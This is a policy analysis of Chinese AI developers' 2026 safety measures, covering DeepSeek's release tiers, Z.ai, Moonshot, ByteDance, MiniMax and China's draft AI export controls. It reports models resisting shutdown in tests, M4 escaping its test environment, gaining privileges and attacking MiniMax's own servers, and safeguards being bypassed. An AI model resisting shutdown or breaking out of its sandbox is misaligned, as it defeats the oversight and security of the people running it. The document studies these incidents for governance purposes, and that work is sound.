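DeepSeek might approve the model for its own website, where guardrails can block requests for attack code. To release the weights, it would first have to meet the L2 conditions for manipulation and loss of control, then do a red-line analysis for cyberattacks. The red line might be completing a ten-step attack on a well-defended network without human help. If the model without guardrails never gets past step three, the evaluators could reasonably find a safety margin. If it regularly reaches step nine, they should withhold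 the weights or remove some of the model's hacking ability and test again.

Suppose DeepSeek withholds the weights, and six months later a competitor publishes an open-weight model that scores 90 on cyberattacks. DeepSeek's unchanged model, at 82, now scores below the strongest open-weight model, so its cyberattack tier falls from L3 to L1 and its release no longer requires the red-line analysis for cyberattacks.

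The argument for this is sensible, since attackers could already download something better and DeepSeek's release would add little to the danger. But if several companies reason this way, one careless release lowers the standard for all the others. Recording cumulative risk, as DeepSeek promises to do, might reveal the problem, but the tiers themselves would not.

The comparison also makes the policy lenient toward DeepSeek's current models. Concordia AI placed the August version of V4 Pro below the open-weight leaders in every area. If DeepSeek used similar reference models, V4 Pro would probably be rated L1 in every area, and DeepSeek could release its weights under the ordinary procedure despite the model's behavior in the shutdown tests.

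The L3 restriction may seldom apply either. Liang told investors in May 2026 that DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind American developers, according to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026). A company that far behind would reach L3 only if it had an unusual strength in one area or caught up. Liang wants to catch up, and spoke of narrowing the gap to six or even three months.

### What DeepSeek still decides for itself

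DeepSeek chooses the reference models, designs the comparison and judges whether a margin is large enough. The policy has no fixed numerical limits. In the example above, the evaluators would have to decide whether a model that reached step six was safe to release, and two careful teams could disagree.

DeepSeek has not promised to publish its full analysis of safety margins. The committee consists of DeepSeek's own staff, and no outsider can veto a release. For L2 models, the company only has to consider a phased release. License terms offer little additional control, because DeepSeek publishes most of its weights under the MIT License, which lets people use a model for almost any purpose.

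Outsiders will be able to check one promise easily. Each new model is supposed to come with a model card, a document that describes the model. The card must confirm that DeepSeek evaluated the model under the policy, name the risks the evaluation covered, summarize the results and explain the decision to release. If a future card lacks this statement, DeepSeek will have clearly broken its promise, though a vague statement would be harder to challenge.

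刘 doubts that companies will strictly follow their own safety rules when those rules conflict with commercial interests. DeepSeek has not yet faced that choice in public, since the policy was only days old in early December 2026.

### Legal duty as an explanation

In April 2026, MIIT and nine other government bodies issued measures that require AI ethics committees. DeepSeek disclosed its committee eight months later, and the committee's name closely follows the official terms for science and technology ethics. The minimum of seven members also matches China's 2023 general rules on ethics review. The law is therefore a good explanation for why the committee exists and takes this form.

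It explains the rest of the policy less well. A company can set up a committee without publishing a rule on when to withhold its most capable models, as Alibaba and other developers have done. DeepSeek may have had to create the committee anyway and then given it a job the company considered useful.

European law may also have influenced the policy. The European Union's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" for the dangers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the EU's 2025 code of practice for such models singles out almost the same four areas as DeepSeek. Concordia AI, which DeepSeek hired, took part in a European AI Office workshop on the requirements for outside evaluators. This doesn't prove that DeepSeek wrote the policy for European regulators, but the overlap would make the company's work easier to present to them.

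### Hope of official favor as an explanation

DeepSeek has reasons to want official goodwill. It plans to list on Shanghai's STAR Market in 2027 and could apply as early as the end of 2026, according to 林. A listing there requires the exchange's approval and registration with the securities regulator. DeepSeek also depends on the state for overseas releases, for which it completed a registration in October 2026. A serious safety policy might reassure the officials who make these decisions.

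The policy's red lines also have an official connection. They come from a framework that Shanghai AI Lab helped write, and the lab's director chairs TC260's working group on AI safety. If that framework shapes future standards, DeepSeek will already be using its categories.

This evidence is circumstantial. No published rule entitles companies with such a policy to a faster listing or an easier export decision. The listing could also have prompted the policy without any hope of favor, because investors want to know how a company manages its risks. And DeepSeek had met the premier and the president before it had any detailed safety policy, so it had little reason to see safety work as the way to win over officials.

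Withholding weights could even disappoint some officials, since TC260 favors rapid innovation and open-source development. DeepSeek's emphasis on its commitment to open weights may be partly aimed at these officials.

### Stronger models and outside criticism

The contents of the policy fit this explanation best. FAR.AI and Concordia AI had found that attackers could get around the model's safeguards, and Concordia AI had measured how much worse the model behaved without guardrails. DeepSeek then promised to test every open-weight candidate without guardrails. Fangcun and Concordia AI had also reported resistance to shutdown, and loss of control is one of the four risks listed in the policy.

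Concordia AI's findings came out only eight days before the policy, so they probably did not prompt it. DeepSeek had commissioned the evaluation earlier, and the evaluation and the policy look more like parts of one effort. The American and Fangcun tests are more likely to have put outside pressure on DeepSeek, although it did not publicly say that it was responding to either.

Liang's position seems to have shifted during 2026. At the May meeting, he told investors that DeepSeek would open even its strongest models and saw no benefit in keeping them closed. According to *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026), the transcript leaked in July and an investor confirmed that it was genuine. In December the company qualified what Liang had said by making its strongest models the hardest to release.

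Liang also predicted in May that models would learn continuously and eventually develop their own successors. The policy lists self-improvement as a form of loss of control. Someone who expects this has a reason to set rules before a model reaches L3, even if today's models are far from it.

Other developers were also becoming more cautious. Tencent had two safety firms test its Hy4 model before release in November 2026. That month, OpenAI said it had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic postponed training its next model until January. These examples may have made it easier for DeepSeek to restrict its own releases, though it had probably begun preparing its 12-page policy before the latest of them.

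More cynically, DeepSeek may want an excuse to stop giving away its best models, though Liang's account of the business gives some reason to doubt this. He says DeepSeek sets prices to recover the cost of its servers in about ten months, which he considers low enough to leave little profit for other companies that host its models. On that reasoning, DeepSeek loses few customers by releasing its weights, and closing them would bring in little extra revenue. That could change after a stock market listing if shareholders press for higher prices.

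## Safety measures at Z.ai, Moonshot, ByteDance and MiniMax, and what prompted them

DeepSeek was one of several Chinese developers that took new precautions in 2026. Z.ai delayed the release of a model's weights, Moonshot deliberately made a model worse at hacking, ByteDance set up a unit for frontier risks, and MiniMax kept some of its new model's abilities from the public. No public evidence links these steps to any official reward. If the companies acted for other reasons, developers don't need official favor to do safety work. But officials may have applied pressure in private.

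| Company | Date in 2026 | Step | What the company gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | August | Delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 by about two weeks | Two weeks of open distribution |
| ByteDance | August and October | Created a data and safety department, then an alignment and preparedness unit | Staff time, some of it from existing teams |
| Moonshot | October | Removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 9.5 points on a hacking test |
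| MiniMax | December | Restricted some abilities of M4 and delayed its weights | Some features and early open distribution |

### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws in software, but the model also became much better at exploiting them. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws, it scored 84.5 percent, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks, it scored 54.4 percent, compared with 24.4 percent for its predecessor and 78 percent for Mythos 5. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai had not aimed to double the ExploitBench score. The model improved because its training rewarded it for exploiting flaws.

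Z.ai said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. In the meantime, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments.

The delay probably cost Z.ai little. The company was already selling access to GLM-5.3 through subscriptions and its API, so for two weeks customers had to buy access from Z.ai instead of running the model themselves or using a cheaper host. The Next Web points out that Z.ai's models have spread around the world because they are free, so a long delay would cost the company more.

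The delay's safety benefit was also limited. Z.ai acknowledged that it can't control how people use or modify the weights after release, so the delay mostly gave defenders a head start. The company said its models had already found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them of critical or high severity, and it offered to scan open-source projects for more. Two weeks is enough time to fix some of these flaws but probably not all.

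The model's test results best explain the delay, since they match the reason Z.ai gave. Z.ai had also signed the AIIA pledge, which calls for "appropriate" safety measures in open releases, and a short delay for testing would fit that promise.

Foreign opinion may have mattered too. The Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models, and Z.ai could have lost American users as a result. Z.ai also had a reputation to protect among cybersecurity defenders. The model-sharing platform Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2 to investigate a security breach after American models refused to help. The August 17 warning by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that open models with cybersecurity skills would help attackers can't have prompted the delay, because he was reacting to GLM-5.3's launch.

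### Moonshot's filtered training data

When Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October, it said it had removed cyber-related data from both the training text and the simulated tasks on which the model practiced, while keeping general coding skills. Z.ai, by contrast, had added hacking exercises to its model's training.

K3.1 Pro scored 81 percent on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws. A similar version without the filtering scored 90.5 percent, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Moonshot therefore used computing power to measure the filtering's effect, and it published a result that many customers would see as a defect. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) calls this section of the announcement unusually frank for a model launch.

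However, the filtering had a fairly small effect. The previous model scored 33 percent, according to Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Without filtering, the new model would have scored 57.5 points higher, and filtering removed 9.5 of those points, about a sixth. The model Moonshot planned to publish was still far better at hacking than the one it replaced.

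Moonshot said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This limit is loose because, if the frontier includes closed American models, Moonshot could release weights almost as dangerous as the best of them without exceeding it.

An outside test may have influenced the company's choice of method. American and British government evaluators had tested the previous model, Kimi K3, on a simulated attack on a corporate network. It completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the most capable American models completed 28.5. But NIST, the US standards agency, reported that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. Removing the skill is a sensible response when a model's refusals don't work, especially if the model has open weights, because users can strip out refusals.

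Moonshot also had political reasons to look responsible. In July the White House's science adviser accused it of distillation, training a model on the output of another company's model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions would be "on the table", according to Lawfare. Filtering out hacking data might make Moonshot a less attractive target, although it has no bearing on whether the company distilled another model. Moonshot was also preparing to list on the stock market, and the threat of sanctions would worry investors.

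Chinese rules are a weaker explanation. About a week before the launch, the government proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malware. Moonshot had to filter the data before training the model, so it must have decided to do so before the ban was proposed. It could have heard about the plans earlier, because officials had been discussing controls since June.

### ByteDance's two new departments

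In August, in the first of its reorganizations, ByteDance reportedly created a top-level department for AI data and safety under Wang Yinglei, a former TikTok executive. Despite its name, the department had little to do with safety. TechNode's *ByteDance Reportedly Forms New AI Data and Safety Department* (2026) describes its work as finding, generating and cleaning training data and checking the data's quality. The department grew out of a data team ByteDance set up in 2023.

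On October 13 the Chinese news site The Paper reported on an internal email announcing a Model-Alignment & Preparedness department at Seed, ByteDance's AI research lab. The department's job is to keep AI agents within the limits people set for them and to reduce the risk that advanced models will help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks*, The Paper called it the first such department at a leading Chinese AI lab.

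Members of ByteDance Seed's Responsible AI team and some employees from its Chat team will move to a new model safety and alignment department, according to TechNode's *ByteDance’s Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026). It is hard to say how much ByteDance is spending on the department, and little will change if the staff keep doing the same work. The department's leader, Yan Lin, reports directly to the head of Seed, which could give safety staff more influence over launches. Seed also plans to work more with outside evaluators, whose published results would be better evidence of a change than the new structure.

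In the email, ByteDance attributed the decision to the growing ability and independence of AI models. Because the email was written for staff, it is somewhat better evidence of the company's thinking than a press release, although executives at a company this size know that such emails leak. Seed also recruits in Singapore and the United States, where a safety department may help it attract researchers.

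Officials may have influenced ByteDance here. Its cloud business had signed the AIIA pledge, whose first clause calls for a specialized safety team. CAICT then recommended OpenAI's Preparedness Framework to signatories as an example, and "Preparedness" is now in the department's name. A month before the email, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2026) reported that China's AI regulator had drawn attention to loss of control and to AI's biological risks, both of which the new department covers. But "preparedness" is a common term among AI researchers, and ByteDance could have taken it directly from OpenAI.

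### MiniMax's restricted release of M4

MiniMax had the most alarming test results of the four. It launched M4, a model with 2.74 trillion parameters, on December 3, the day DeepSeek published its policy on open weights. During training and testing, M4 found many serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source software. It also combined flaws to escape its test environment, gain greater privileges on outside machines and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure. The company strengthened its internal defenses in response.

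MiniMax restricted some of these abilities in the public version and delayed releasing the weights. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that the company will offer the restricted abilities separately to a small number of "compliant domestic research institutions".

Codebreaking was another concern. MiniMax's head of AI safety said an M4 model had broken several algorithms submitted to NIST, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *MiniMax restricts some M4 capabilities and delays weights release over encryption-breaking concerns* (2026). CoinLab's *MiniMax weakens M4 cyber skills, keeps cipher-cracking MIM internal* (2026) instead attributes the codebreaking to MIM, a separate internal model that only vetted researchers can use. If CoinLab is right, MiniMax withheld both its codebreaking model and some of M4's hacking skills.

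MiniMax had been more open about codebreaking in November, when it published AI-discovered attacks on experimental encryption schemes, along with papers and code, ten days before the launch, according to TechNode's *MiniMax publishes AI-discovered cryptographic attacks with papers and code* (2026). This doesn't necessarily contradict its later caution. Cryptographers routinely publish attacks on experimental schemes so that nobody adopts a weak one, but a model that can find new attacks would also help people who want to break schemes already in use.

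MiniMax also had commercial reasons to restrict M4. The company is publicly listed and had faced an outcry over its pricing half a year earlier, after releasing its M3 model, according to TMTPost's *M4给MiniMax续命*. Telling the public that a model is too good at hacking to release in full also advertises it. As long as the weights are unavailable, customers have to use M4 through MiniMax's own service.

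MiniMax also needed to reassure its customers. A week before the launch, a security researcher named it as the company whose cloud systems had exposed users' confidential data, including data from users who had opted out of storage (The News International, *MiniMax data exposure warning*, 2026). A model that could attack MiniMax's own infrastructure would have made that problem worse.

MiniMax's decision to limit access to "domestic" institutions is the strongest sign of official influence in any of the four cases. A company worried only about criminals could vet laboratories in Singapore or Britain too, so the limit makes more sense if MiniMax was also thinking about export rules or national security. It had won state approval for the global use of its models in October, according to AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026). The restrictions on M4 came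 too late to earn that approval, but MiniMax may have hoped they would help it get the next one.

### Could private guidance explain all four?

Officials were talking to some of these companies before any of them acted. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, cites a July report that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting overseas access to their best models, possibly by barring public release. Z.ai announced its delay the following month. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* stresses that officials had not decided anything at that stage.

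A company that has heard officials consider a ban on open releases has a strong reason to look careful. If it acts to keep its permission to publish weights, it is responding to official favor even if it receives nothing new. Fear of future rules could motivate companies in the same way. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* says that Beijing may regulate open models in tiers according to their risk, and a company that already staged its releases would find such a system easier to comply with.

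The details don't fit a direct order very well, though. The ministry's talks were about foreign access, but Z.ai planned to give foreigners the full weights after two weeks, and ByteDance's new department doesn't limit access. Moonshot and MiniMax, which aren't among the companies reported to have attended the meetings, went further than Z.ai and ByteDance, which are. If officials had asked for something specific, the four companies' responses would probably have been more alike.

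Leaders' public statements did not clearly call for restraint either. In July, Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control, but in the same speech he said that China must "encourage open source and openness" (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*). A company could have used that speech to justify publishing its weights or holding them back.

Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, based on conversations around the same conference, found that Chinese labs generally treated safety as a matter of compliance and that regulators still cared mostly about content. That makes the labs' steps over the following months more surprising, because no published rule required them. But Asia Society also expected proposals about cyber, biological and chemical misuse to be better received in China than warnings about loss of control. Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax all concentrated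 on cyberattacks, perhaps because officials take that danger seriously or because it appeared in the companies' own tests.

Moonshot is the best evidence that a company will act without a visible reward. It was not among the first signatories of the AIIA pledge, it made its decision before the government published the draft export rules, and a foreign test had exposed the weakness it tried to fix. One clear case would be enough to show that official favor is not necessary, but Moonshot's is not completely clear, because a private conversation with a regulator would leave no public trace and the company needs official goodwill for its future releases.

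The four cases can't show how much more companies would do if officials rewarded them. These companies took safety measures, while most of the models SemiAnalysis reviewed came with no safety disclosure. A reward might have little effect on a company that has just seen its model attack its own servers. It could matter more to a company with less alarming results and a launch date to meet.

### Praise in the state media

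On December 8, five days after M4's launch, the Global Times published Ma's article praising the new caution. The newspaper belongs to the Communist Party's main media group. The article quoted Liu Wei, a professor at a Beijing university, who called the tighter release rules "self-initiated" and said they showed that Chinese companies were responsible.

This praise came too late to explain any of the four steps, but it could encourage further steps if companies expect more praise and want it. So far they have little reason to count on it. Ma names MiniMax, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot, but not ByteDance or Z.ai, which had delayed the release of its weights almost four months earlier.

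Companies can also get this kind of attention without doing anything for safety. In July, the same newspaper celebrated a series of product launches as "concentrated breakthroughs" in *Chinese firms including DeepSeek, MiniMax unveil new AI achievements* (Liu, 2026). That summer, the Beijing city government promoted Kimi K3 for its size and abilities, three months before Moonshot announced its filtering. Two days before Ma's article, the Global Times covered M4 for its efficient use of Chinese chips. MiniMax would have had good publicity in the state media even if it had released M4 in full.

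The article praises responsible Chinese companies partly to support Ma's criticism of foreigners who "hype" the dangers of Chinese open models. Ma also mentions a call by Anthropic's chief executive for any pause in AI development to include China. The praise may therefore depend on how much the government needs such examples, and could stop when the dispute turns to other issues.

It may be more useful to companies as reassurance, because officials prefer open source. Liu Wei told the Global Times that the stricter rules were "not an abandonment of open sourcing". The Global Times is a party newspaper, so the quote suggests that officials will tolerate some restraint. This could matter to a company that already wants to delay a release but worries about the reaction.

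MiniMax may soon have to decide again whether to restrict a model. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that its founder, Yan Junjie, gave M4 only 50 points out of 100 and promised a stronger version soon. If MiniMax restricts that version too, the praise may have contributed to the decision, but a stronger model will probably also be better at hacking, which would be sufficient reason to restrict it.

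## Permission to release model weights abroad

The Ministry of Commerce began requiring companies to register exports of certain AI technologies seven weeks before MiniMax held back M4's weights. Publishing a model's weights can count as such an export, because anyone abroad can download them. Officials therefore have a new favor to grant, permission to release weights abroad, which is separate from domestic filing with the CAC.

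### Why companies want to publish abroad

Chinese open-source models had passed 10 billion cumulative downloads worldwide by August 2026, according to an MIIT official quoted in 人民邮电报's *我国人工智能开源大模型全球累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026). An assistant commerce minister repeated the figure in September, according to 羊城派's *商务部：中国的人工智能大模型全球累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026). Fewer people use the models than the figure suggests, since one developer can download the same model many times, but two ministries evidently considered it worth publicizing.

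Foreign customers matter to the companies because domestic customers pay so little. Asia Society found that text models and general assistants earn hardly any meaningful revenue in China and that foreign demand has become the companies' main source of growth.

A company can serve foreign customers through its own API without publishing any weights, but Webster gives several reasons to publish them. Open releases attract attention, which helps start-ups find investors and researchers. Chinese companies are also short of chips, so they struggle to serve many users while training their next model. Open weights let other companies do some of the serving, and Moonshot and Alibaba have sought a share of the revenue from those outside hosts.

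Alibaba depends less on permission to release weights abroad than a start-up does, because it has a large cloud business. Earlier in 2026 it offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API, which Webster considers a commercial decision. It went back to publishing the weights of its top models with Qwen 3.8. Permission to publish abroad is probably worth more to DeepSeek or Moonshot.

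### From the Manus case to talks with developers

The NDRC had already blocked one overseas deal in April 2026, Meta's purchase of Manus, a Chinese-founded start-up that makes AI agents. Manus had moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, and Meta had announced in December of that year that it would buy the company for at least $2 billion. 荣 (2026) argues in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* that this case did much to turn China's control of AI exports into a formal system.

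In May, Chinese legal experts discussed how to regulate open-source AI. A journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary of their proposal, which had three tiers. Developers of basic tools would complete a simple filing, and developers of more advanced technology would undergo a security review. The most sensitive frontier models would stay in China or remain unpublished.

The Ministry of Commerce then led a series of meetings with technology companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. According to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report of July 8 carried by The Straits Times, participants discussed limits on the most advanced models, both closed and open. Officials also raised the idea of treating leaks of proprietary AI technology as national security offenses. The report's sources said the limits might apply only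 to future models and might never take effect.

Two of those sources said Chinese officials were deeply worried that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos model to exploit software flaws. The United States was also restricting access. In June it had ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from using its Fable and Mythos models, which led the company to switch them off temporarily for everyone.

The talks seem to have been part of drafting the export rules. Yuyuan Tantian's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), an article by a social media account tied to the state broadcaster, says the drafting began in the first half of the year and that officials consulted research institutes, industry groups and leading companies. Two lawyers who took part told the account that the published draft reflected many of the companies' concerns. The account has reason to present the process as friendly because of its state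 ties, but the draft's generous exceptions make the claim plausible. There is no sign that officials chose whom to consult based on safety records.

### What the October draft covers

On October 16, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 are AI technologies, and the rest are in biomedicine and solar power. Companies would need a license to export a restricted technology and could not export a prohibited one at all. The public had until November 15 to comment.

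The proposed bans include technology that uses AI to generate and vary malicious code. They also cover models trained on "core data" (the most sensitive category in Chinese data law) and high-performance agents built mainly for defense, critical infrastructure or core government work.

The restrictions would affect more of the well-known developers. According to 荣, the core technology of a large model falls under them if it meets any one of these conditions:

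- The developer used at least 10^26 computing operations.
- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- The model ranks among the world's ten most capable.

The restrictions also cover models trained on "important data", a less sensitive category. Agents have their own thresholds, such as coordinating at least 60 agents at once or choosing correctly among 200 outside tools at least 90 percent of the time.

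Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek's V4 Pro has only 1.6 trillion, but it ranks in the top ten. The draft would hardly affect versions that have already been published, because it exempts technology that is already public. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so Baidu could not use that exemption for it.

How a company takes its model abroad matters as much as the model. The commerce ministry explained in its answers to reporters (2026) how officials would treat each route.

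| How a restricted model reaches foreigners | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| API, website, app or online software service | Outside the controls |
| Lightweight version that runs on a user's device | Outside the controls |
| Weights or research already public | Outside the controls |
| New open-source release | Automatic license or similar easing |
| Installation on the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic license or similar easing possible |
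| Other installation on servers abroad | Ordinary license |

The ministry says that with automatic licensing, a company could export almost as soon as it reports the export. For most open releases, the draft would add paperwork and a short delay. Private transfers, such as installing an unpublished model on a foreign customer's servers, would face stricter treatment. This fits a concern about losing technology to foreign buyers better than a concern about misuse, since a criminal can download open weights but would find it hard to get a private copy from Baidu.

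### Registration in the meantime

The ministry did not wait for the final catalogue. From October 16 until the revised version takes effect, companies must register before they export any of the listed technologies, even if the export is already under way. In its announcement, the Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) lists the transactions that count:

- transferring ownership of the technology abroad
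- licensing it for use abroad
- a foreign party becoming its owner or controller
- other cases that the ministry specifies

The third item describes deals like Meta's purchase of Manus. An open release can fall under the second item, because open weights normally come with a license that lets foreigners use them.

Companies decide for themselves whether they have to register. The form mainly covers the technology's exporter and recipient, its destination and intended use, and the value of the export. It suits a sale to a single customer but is awkward for a free release, which has no particular recipient and no price.

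On October 22, Yuyuan Tantian announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and gone ahead with open release and overseas licensing. The ministry had published its rules on Friday, October 16, so the two companies finished in less than a week, which is very little time for officials to examine a frontier model. The announcement does not suggest that officials tried to examine the companies' models.

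Some reports, including *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), called the result an approval, though the latter also notes that people outside China could already use DeepSeek's models. "Registration" is more accurate, because the published rules for the interim period list no grounds on which the ministry could refuse a company that fills in the form.

Yuyuan Tantian cited DeepSeek and MiniMax to answer fears that China was ending AI exports. "AI companies can continue with their commercialization efforts as usual," the account wrote, as translated in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026). The two companies gained some useful publicity, since foreign customers now had a semi-official assurance that their models would remain available. Both had signed the AIIA pledge, but so had Alibaba, Baidu and Z.ai, which the account did not mention.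 The simplest explanation is that DeepSeek and MiniMax registered first. Neither DeepSeek's release policy nor MiniMax's restrictions on M4 existed yet.

### Whether safety work counts

The ministry cited safety as a reason for the controls. Its spokesperson spoke of preventing misuse and keeping AI "always under human control", and warned that malicious-code technology could endanger national security if non-state or malicious actors obtained it. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) puts more weight on national security and competition with Washington. The list reflects both motives, since it includes hacking tools as well as chip design.

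Under the announcement and the ministry's explanation, permission depends on a model's size, ability, training data and use, not on a safety test, a published policy or a pledge. Suppose two companies each want to publish a model with 2.5 trillion parameters. One has spent three months testing whether its model helps people make biological weapons, and the other has done no testing. Both models are restricted because of their size, and both companies can get an automatic license. If a third company's model has 500 billion parameters, ranks fifteenth in the world and answers any question about pathogens, it falls below all the general thresholds, so the company may not need a license.

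The items on hacking come closest to a safety condition. The draft would prohibit exports of malicious-code technology and restrict exports of technology that uses AI to help find software flaws. The ministry's explanation leaves open whether a general-purpose model with strong hacking skills would fall under either item. If officials decided that it did, a developer would have a legal reason to remove those skills before publishing the weights, as Moonshot partly did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Even then, officials would be judging what the model can do, so a company would get no credit for promising to test it.

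The draft also favors some countries. The ministry promises "more convenience and support" for certain exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, even though Yuyuan Tantian criticizes the United States for sorting countries into camps. China launched the organization in July with 29 founding signatories, none of them a major Western democracy. This written advantage goes beyond the ordinary exceptions in the export rules and depends on membership in the organization.

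### Would Beijing stop open releases?

The value of this permission depends on whether companies believe officials might refuse it. In August 2026, between the reported meetings and the draft, Webster argued against assuming that a crackdown was coming. The government could already stop a release by legal or other means but had allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so Webster inferred that officials did not consider the risk unacceptable.

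In Webster's view, Xi's July endorsement of "open source and openness" doesn't settle the matter, because the phrase goes back to a 2017 plan written before today's language models existed. Webster thinks the leadership wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

Webster then considers what might lead officials to impose a ban. Political dissent is an unlikely cause, because the state already monitors the platforms where dissidents would have to organize. Cyberattacks are a more serious possibility, but China was vulnerable to skilled foreign hackers before these models appeared, and an attacker needs expertise and computing power as well as a good model. A disaster traced to a Chinese model could make a ban more likely, partly because it would damage the country's reputation. So could a demonstration that a model can help create a new pathogen. Chinese officials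 may also expect American companies, whose models are about six months ahead, to run into such dangers first, which would give China time to react.

Reports of the commerce ministry's meetings support a more cautious reading. According to Gradient Flow, the options discussed in July ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models in China. Officials would have had little reason to discuss the strictest option with the companies that make the models if they had never intended to limit open releases.

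Yet leaders of Chinese laboratories who spoke to Asia Society's contributors at the Shanghai conference that month said they felt no government pressure to close their models, and described Alibaba's more closed approach as a business decision. Asia Society offered three explanations for the conflict with the press reports: the laboratories didn't yet know about the plans, officials disagreed among themselves, or the limits under discussion were narrower than a general move to closed models.

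The October draft fits the third explanation best, since it gives open releases some of the most lenient treatment on the list. Ignorance is an unlikely explanation for Alibaba, ByteDance or Z.ai, whose representatives reportedly attended the meetings, but it could apply to other laboratories. Executives may also have withheld what they knew, since anyone who had taken part in confidential talks with a ministry would be unlikely to describe them to foreign visitors at a conference.

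Webster's prediction has held up well so far. But the draft makes future limits easier to impose, because officials would no longer need to invent a procedure for stopping a release. They could remove open-source models from automatic licensing, or lengthen the review for the largest ones. A developer planning its next model has to allow for such changes, even if it expects an automatic license this time.

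### How officials could attach a safety condition

Nothing in the published draft links automatic licensing to safety work, but the ministry could add a link with few changes. It could keep the quick route for open releases and require developers of restricted models to submit test results with their applications.

The tests would have to examine the weights without server guardrails. An institute such as CAICT could check the results on cyberattack and biological weapons risks. If the results were acceptable, the company would receive its license at once. If they weren't, the company could retrain the model, remove the dangerous ability or give access only to selected researchers. DeepSeek already plans to make similar decisions internally under its release tiers, so it would be better prepared.

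The three tiers that legal experts proposed in May would allow this, because a security review of advanced models could include such tests. Webster also expects that officials alarmed by a new danger might require specific precautions, such as removing hazardous information from training data, while letting open releases continue. Washington set a precedent when it lifted its export controls on Fable after Anthropic added new safeguards, according to The Straits Times, though Mythos remained limited to trusted organizations.

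A condition like this would reward safety work more directly than anything officials now offer. Companies that met it would get permission faster, which matters a great deal when competitors publish new models every few weeks. They could also easily see the benefit by comparing their wait with that of other companies.

The ministry would have to give up some of the speed it advertised in October, though. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within days, while a careful test of a large model can take weeks. Officials would also need a penalty for any company that submits misleading results. They could not recall the weights, so the most useful penalty would be a slower review of the company's next model.

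## Whether outsiders should address Beijing or the firms

A foreign government, company or foundation that wants Chinese developers in a safety agreement can offer a benefit for joining the agreement or keeping to it, but it has to decide whom to approach. The Chinese government can stop a model's release, but the companies build the models and would have to do the safety work. Organizations such as CAICT and CnAISDA have contacts in both the government and the companies, but little power over either.

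### The case for Beijing

Beijing can require all developers to test their models. A company that spends a month testing a model may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't, so each company has a reason to wait for the others. A rule that binds them all removes that reason and covers companies that would never volunteer. Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended the Shanghai AI conference in July 2026 for Asia Society, found that developers follow the government's rules and already consider them burdensome. If companies do what regulators require and little more, changing the requirements is the surest way to get more testing.

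Beijing can also keep a company out of a foreign agreement. It blocked the sale of Manus to Meta, and in 2026 officials discussed treating leaks of proprietary AI technology as national security offenses. A developer that lets a foreign laboratory examine an unreleased model has to consider whether officials would call that a leak. A careful developer would ask them first, so an outsider who approached the firm would end up dealing with Beijing anyway.

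In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion article for the Chinese outlet Caixin, Abiri (2026) also wants governments to take the lead. Abiri argues that warnings about AI incidents help only after something has gone wrong, and proposes that China and the United States next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. Kristy Loke, another Asia Society contributor, favors selective coordination between the two governments because the leading AI powers have the most to lose from unsafe development.

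One objection to dealing with Beijing is that an agreement on "safety" could give foreign approval to political censorship, since Chinese regulators still care mainly about content. The two sides could guard against this by listing the dangers the agreement covers, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and leaving out political content.

Skeptics also point out that the deals under discussion would require Beijing to give up little and Washington a lot. Graylin agrees with them about Beijing's motives but thinks an arrangement is worth having if it improves on the present situation and gives each side something new to verify, even if Beijing gives up nothing.

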